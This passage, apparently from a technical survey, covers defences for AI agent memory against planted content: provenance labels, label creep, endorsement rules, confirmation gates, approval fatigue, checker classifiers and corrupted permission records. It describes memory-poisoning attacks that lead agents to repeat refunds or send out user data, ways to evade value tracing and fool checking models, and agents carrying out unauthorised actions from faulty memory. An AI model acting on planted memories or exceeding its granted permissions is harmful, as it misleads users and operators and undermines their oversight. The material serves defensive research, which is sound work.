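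Finally, the check must identify the memories behind a tool call. This is easy when the agent copies an account number from a note into a payment, but harder when it pieces the number together from several notes or changes the number's form. In one of Louck's supporting studies, the software traced a value to its source by comparing text, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value.

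A memory can also influence a call without supplying any of its arguments. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evidence for an action from its cause, and notes that a false memory may cause an action without being evidence for it. Suppose a planted note says that Ana's refund never arrived, and the agent requests another $60. The amount, order number and account all come from the retailer's own records, so every argument has a good label, but the refund is still a mistake. Hu and colleagues accept this limit and protect only the arguments because, they argue, no label can capture how the model reached its decision. The retailer would still need a rule in its refund system against refunding the same order twice.

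Labels on tool calls don't protect the agent's answers either. Louck reports that untrusted memories still influenced answers under every defence tested, including TMA-NM.

### Label creep and lost usefulness

Under Biba's rule, a label can fall automatically but can rise only through a deliberate act. As the agent summarises summaries and merges notes, more and more of its memory becomes untrusted, an effect known as label creep.

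A simple calculation shows how fast it can happen. If a share p of the inputs is external, and a new memory combines n inputs chosen independently, the chance that it contains nothing external is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in 20 is external, a memory made from ten inputs has about a 60% chance of containing no external content, and a memory made from 50 has about an 8% chance. The retailer's nightly job, which merges notes from many conversations, would soon produce almost nothing that could support a refund. Employees would then have to approve routine actions one by one or relax the rule.

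Labeling smaller pieces of content reduces the problem. Ouyang and Hou compared a rule that refused any sensitive call when the context contained untrusted text with one that checked the source of each argument. They used 13 scripted cases involving payments, emails, files and data transfers, each with a mixture of trusted and untrusted text. The first rule allowed none of the legitimate actions. The second allowed or repaired nine of them and blocked every value from the attacker. In Ana's case, a rule that checks each argument can accept the $60 figure from the order record even though the supplier's page is in the same conversation.

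In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of lost usefulness. They tested several defences with four models on MPBench, the benchmark Dash and colleagues built. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory. They also measured how often the agent recalled something the user had explicitly asked it to keep, and how often it avoided asserting a claim about the user that a document had only suggested.

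| Range over four models, % | Attack success | Recall of requested memories | Avoids suggested claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10.9–49.8 | 71.5–79.5 | 35.1–45.8 |
| MemLineage | 8.3–45.4 | 67.9–81.1 | 35.3–56.5 |
| TMA-NM | 0.5–2.7 | 2.0–9.6 | 94.7–98.7 |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2 | 83.1–86.3 | 48.4–51.4 |

TMA-NM stopped nearly all attacks but also lost nearly everything the user had asked the agent to remember. On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two people, its accuracy was almost the same as without a defence. The loss seems to occur when memories are formed alongside outside documents, as expected from label creep. Louck found no loss of usefulness, but in those tests independent trusted sources supported the legitimate actions based on external information. Louck's design also lets untrusted memories appear in answers with a note of their origin, so Li and colleagues'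 version may be stricter.

MemLineage did poorly because this test scored answers, and MemLineage is designed to restrict only sensitive calls while leaving memories available for answers.

Li and colleagues' own system, SAFE-Mem, labels each claim separately, and the label determines how the agent may use it. The labels, from least to most binding on the agent, are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. By default, a claim from a web page counts only as a description. The agent may report that a supplier's page announces a recall, but it can't treat the recall as Ana's preference or as permission to pay her. Claims in Ana's own words can get more binding labels, as can outside claims that she explicitly asks the agent to keep.

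The results suggest that finer labels can recover much of the lost memory, but Li and colleagues tested their own system, SAFE-Mem, against their own versions of its rivals. SAFE-Mem also still presented as fact claims that a document had only suggested in about half of the relevant cases. It retrieved four passages of original text in addition to four claims, while the others retrieved only four facts, so part of its advantage in recall may come from the extra text.

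*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the downsides of memory defences when nobody is attacking. The study used 750 turns from five LoCoMo conversations and 255 questions, and repeated each condition three times. It compared an undefended agent with agents that used a filter for suspicious phrases, a provenance check, a model that checked new messages for anomalies, a model that screened retrieved memories, or all four together.

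None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, although the study could not rule out a loss of a few percentage points. The phrase filter and the provenance check used no extra tokens. The anomaly detector increased token use by 1.5%, the screening of retrieved memories by 3.0%, and all four defences together by 4.5%.

The conversations do not record where each message came from, so the software treated every turn as the user's and the provenance check never blocked anything. The result therefore provides no evidence about label creep. An agent that reads suppliers' pages all day would be a very different test. The finding that the check uses no extra tokens is easier to generalise, because comparing stored labels does not require a model call. MemLineage would need one call for each write if the operator chose a model to judge influence.

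Average accuracy can also hide losses. The model that screened retrieved memories dropped 2.2% of those it judged, which removed at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions. A blind review of 50 dropped memories found that the content justified dropping only two of them. An earlier version of the study reported that this defence reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from running the defended agent on a different model from the undefended one, and that the remaining 1.5 points were too small to distinguish from zero.

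## How untrusted content gains authority: confirmation and remembered permissions

Suppose Ana wants to send back a kettle and asks the agent to find the supplier's returns address and book a courier. The address comes from the supplier's page, so it carries the *external* label. A strict rule would let the agent read the address to her but not use it to book the courier. To be useful, an agent needs a way for a principal to decide that a particular piece of outside content is good enough to act on.

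Security researchers call this decision endorsement. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines it as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. A system that allows endorsement cannot guarantee that untrusted content never affects a trusted action. Any weaker guarantee depends on how the system controls endorsement.

### What a confirmation has to name

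Suppose the agent tells Ana that it has found the address, that a courier costs $12 and that it could save the details for next time. Ana replies, "Yes, go ahead." Her answer could cover one of these things or all three. If the model interprets her answer, injected content can lead it to treat her "yes" as permission for something she never considered.

For a policy check to rely on a confirmation, the runtime itself must record the principal, the exact value, the action and the scope. The principal is Ana, who must have authority over what she confirms. She can confirm where her own parcel should go, but not that the retailer owes her $190. The value is the complete address, not a description of it. The action is booking a courier, which doesn't include changing her saved home address. The scope limits how long the confirmation lasts and how often the agent may use it, such as only once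 for this return.

Louck's TMA-NM puts most of this into a single-use token that covers the tool, the value, the amount, the time and a number that never repeats. The runtime makes a call only if it matches an unused token. If the address changes between Ana's click and the courier booking, the token no longer matches.

### Non-malleable information flow

An encryption scheme is malleable if an attacker can turn one encrypted message into another with a related meaning without being able to read either. Cecchetti and colleagues found a similar weakness in endorsement. In their example, Alice and Bob submit sealed bids to an auctioneer. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but the software lets him construct his own by adding 1 to hers. The auctioneer endorses the result as Bob's bid, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

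Their rule against this, transparent endorsement, lets a system endorse a value only if the party that supplied it could have read it. A companion rule, robust declassification, governs the release of secrets. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) informally describes it as requiring that an attacker who interferes learn no more than one who only watches. Non-malleable information flow combines the two rules. Detecting a violation can require comparing four runs, so a monitor that sees a single session can't enforce the property exactly. Cecchetti and colleagues instead enforce it with a programming language whose type system rejects unsafe programs.

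Louck applies transparent endorsement to agent memory but describes it differently. In Louck's version, only a principal trusted on the data may raise its label, and untrusted data can't be used to justify its own endorsement. This still aims to keep an attacker from controlling what gains authority, but it drops the original condition about who could read the value.

When a confirmation prompt shows only a summary, the user can end up approving text they haven't seen. Suppose a supplier's page contains a returns address and a planted instruction to favour that supplier. The agent stores both but asks Ana only whether to save the returns address. She agrees, and the runtime marks all the stored text as confirmed, including the instruction.

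The original definition of transparent endorsement allows this, because the supplier wrote the text and could read all of it. The prompt still fails the broader aim, because the page could have influenced the model that wrote the summary. Ana can endorse only what she saw, so ordinary code has to copy the stored text into the prompt and mark exactly that text as confirmed.

### PerMIT: confirming the exact value

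*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds a memory system around such a prompt. The system divides the work between two models. The protected model plans and calls tools but can't read outside content that nobody has confirmed, so a quarantined reader with no tools searches that content. When the reader finds something, the protected model receives only a handle, a reference that it can pass to a tool but can't open. An unsuccessful search returns the same kind of handle, so the handle doesn't reveal whether the reader found anything.

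In Ana's case, the reader picks the address out of the stored page, and the protected model passes the address's handle to the courier tool. The runtime pauses the call at a gate and shows Ana the exact text, the tool that would receive it, the task and the source. It shows facts it has verified, such as the channel the text came through, separately from the source's claims about itself. If Ana accepts, the runtime sends the tool exactly the text she saw and saves a new copy marked as confirmed for that tool. The original stays untrusted. If the reader had picked out a planted instruction instead, Ana would see it in full and could refuse.

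Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design and checked the core of both with Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The first, Action Integrity, guarantees that for every argument that reaches a sensitive tool, the user either typed that exact value or accepted it, character for character, for that tool.

Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂. Both begin from the same state, with the same typed input, random choices and schedule, but their untrusted content may differ. If DT(ρ) is the full record of what the runtime displayed and what the user decided, and Beh(ρ) is what the protected model did, then

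DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Planted text can therefore change the protected model's behaviour only if it also changes the display record. This guarantee is weaker than requiring the same behaviour whatever the page contains, but it lets the agent use an address once Ana has confirmed it.

Both theorems assume that the source labels are correct, that stored text never changes and that the display is faithful. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever accepts a value intends exactly that value for the named tool. If Ana clicks without reading, that assumption is false, but the runtime still sends the parcel.

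PerMIT's confirmations are also broader than Louck's tokens. Each is tied to a value and a tool, but not to the purpose, the time or the call's other arguments. If Ana confirms an account number to pay one bill, the agent can use it for another payment without asking again. It can also combine values she confirmed separately into a transaction that nobody reviewed as a whole. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval prompt restate the user's intent and show both the exact action and the combined consequence. Louck's tokens avoid the reuse problem but require more prompts.

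### What PerMIT's tests measured

Jiang and colleagues used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants text in an agent's memory. In a later session, a request about a sensitive subject such as health or tax triggers the agent to try to send the user's data to the attacker. Without a defence, 0% to 80% of attacks succeeded on the four main models, depending on the model and the type of memory.

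With PerMIT, no attack succeeded on any of the seven models tested when a language model made the decisions at the gate, whether the agent's own model or a much smaller one did the checking. But on the four main models, a gate that accepted everything also kept attack success to 10% or less. The reader sometimes returned clean text or refused the attack, so the gate didn't always receive a harmful value. The zero success rate is therefore better evidence for the complete system than for the checking model's judgement. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested attacks tailored to a live checking model.

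The checking models also refused harmless values. On the four main models, the agent's own model rejected 9% to 14% of them, and two small models rejected 8% to 32%. With Kimi K2.5 as the agent, the main score for useful memory was 50.3 with one small checker and 89.7 with a simulated user who always decided correctly. Three of the agents reached the gate about once per harmless test, so a person doing the checking would have many decisions to make. No people took part, and the team didn't measure human effort.

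### How people respond to approval prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when asked about the work as a whole.

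Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with its own classifier. Even so, a refusal rate this low makes it hard to assume that a click means the person intends the displayed value.

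This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information, which is also the fault in Ana's summary prompt. A prompt to run a script, for example, may show only its file name, so the user approves code that the prompt doesn't display.

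Many people respond by switching the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" silently widens what the system trusts. A less risky way to reduce prompts is to confine the agent to a sandbox and automatically approve its actions there, which cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The sandbox must be set up correctly, and it can't verify whether a supplier's address is genuine.

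Letting users write permission rules in advance may not help much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), only 26 of participants' 140 rules settled a decision beforehand, and the rest required the agent to ask the user. Under these policies, 148 actions ran that went beyond the user's task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. The policies blocked less overreach than an ordinary human-in-the-loop design.

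These results also bear on PerMIT's version for shared memory, where an entry can become available to everyone without further checks after ten users accept it. Jiang and colleagues calculate a risk of at most 0.9% per attempt to spread a poisoned entry, assuming that attackers control two of the ten accounts and that honest reviewers catch 60% of poisoned entries. The chance that all eight honest reviewers accept a poisoned entry is then 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with commands, the chance would be 0.864⁸, or about 31%.

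### Approval by a second model

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Its block rate didn't fall in longer sessions. A model seems much more reliable at stopping recognisably dangerous commands than a person who has already answered dozens of prompts.

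Other evidence for the classifier is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. In a Trajectory Labs test, none of 720 planted attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without the classifier, so there was little room for improvement.

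A checking model, like a detector of injected text, can't tell a false address from a real one by its wording. Ana knows whether her neighbour lives at number 14, but the model can check this only if she or a trusted record has supplied the address. If neither the person approving the action nor the model has the supplier's real returns address, the retailer needs an authenticated list of suppliers more than another approval.

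A checking model may also read text that an attacker wrote to influence it. In Apollo Research's tests, Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If every customer's agent used the same checker, one text that fooled it could work against all of them. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, poisoned entries were likewise more likely to spread when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

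Another approach is to predict what each user would choose. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) was right 94.4% of the time when it was highly confident, and 66.9% of the time when it had no history of the user's decisions. But the study found that users grant more access than necessary, and a model trained on their choices could learn to do the same.

The retailer can combine these checks by limiting what each may decide. Fixed rules refuse calls that nobody should approve, and a model may block suspicious ones but can't endorse anything. The runtime then asks Ana only about values she can judge. With fewer prompts, she is more likely to read each one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

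### Permissions that the agent remembers

Even when a person confirms a permission carefully, the agent's record of it may leave out its limits. Suppose a manager raises Ana's refund limit to $300 and cancels the increase a week later. If the agent's notes record the increase but not the cancellation, a later session may treat $300 as her current limit. This can happen without an attack, and a check on the note's source would pass it because the manager did grant the increase.

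*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) measured this failure with a benchmark called EAL-Bench. One model, the writer, reads an organisation's messages about permissions, limits and cancellations and turns them into memory. Another model, the executor, receives a request and only that memory. Ordinary code keeps a hidden ledger that determines whether the request was really authorised. The tests covered purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, with seven writers and two executors.

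In one case, a buyer could spend up to $6,000 with a supplier on lunches and coffee. A later message narrowed the permission to lunches. Then a routine record listed the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The writer treated the record as a change in permission, and the executor placed a $6,000 order for refreshments.

The results depended heavily on whether the writer updated the memory from the whole history at once or from only its previous notes and the latest batch of messages. The table averages the three fields.

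| Memory | Unauthorised requests carried out, % | Legitimate requests carried out, % |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written from the whole history | 1.3 | 97.4 |
| Structured records, written from the whole history | 0.8 | 95.9 |
| Free text, updated in steps | 14.9 | 90.2 |
| Structured records, updated in steps | 27.7 | 94.5 |
| Structured records, updated in steps and rebuilt every three batches | 4.3 | 96.0 |

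Cerruti and colleagues found that when memory was kept as structured records and updated in steps, it wrongly showed up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests as permitted. The executor carried out those requests in 99.0% of trials. When they replaced the memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, the executor carried out an unauthorised request in 1 of 390 trials. Using a different executor made almost no difference. The executor was following its records, so training it to respect permissions more strictly wouldn't solve the problem.

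Some errors came from statements that had no authority, including the agent's own logs. When the researchers fed those logs back into memory, writers created 171 permission records that cited only the logs, compared with 4 when the updates had neutral content. Other errors occurred when a writer failed to save a genuine change in a valid form, so the old permission stayed in force.

Rebuilding memory from the full history helped, but later updates could corrupt it again. In a small purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two more updates followed it. Telling writers to record only permissions from authorised approvers helped in purchasing and finance, but in cybersecurity it raised unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4% because writers more often failed to save important changes.

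The cases are synthetic, and the executor could consult only the memory. The error rates may not carry over to real deployments, particularly those where a policy check can look up current permissions.

### A permission record outside the model's notes

The retailer should keep current permissions in a record that the runtime maintains and the policy check reads. The agent's notes can still mention the $300 limit, for example to explain an earlier refund, but the check doesn't rely on them.

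A permission record kept in ordinary code can still be wrong if a model fills it in. In one of Cerruti and colleagues' defences, a model extracted each change from the messages, and code applied the changes in order. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.0% to 68.6%, mainly because the model missed changes. Entries should instead come directly from the act that grants or cancels a permission. When the manager changes Ana's limit in the staff system, that system updates the record. When Ana accepts an address, the runtime saves the confirmation with its exact value, action and scope.

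Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, uses such records to control who may see a memory. Each grant applies to one stored item, and summaries made from that item don't inherit it. The runtime checks the current grants before every call to the model, so a cancellation takes effect at the next call. In tests on 10,000 generated histories, no forbidden item reached the model, whereas ordinary retrieval included forbidden items in 82% of the contexts it assembled. The design doesn't govern actions, but the retailer could apply its rule about summaries to them, so that a note summarising Ana's confirmation never counts as a new confirmation.

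Ana also needs a way to see and cancel what she has approved. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already given. If the runtime records Ana's confirmations, the retailer could list the active ones on her account page and let her cancel any of them without relying on the agent's memory.
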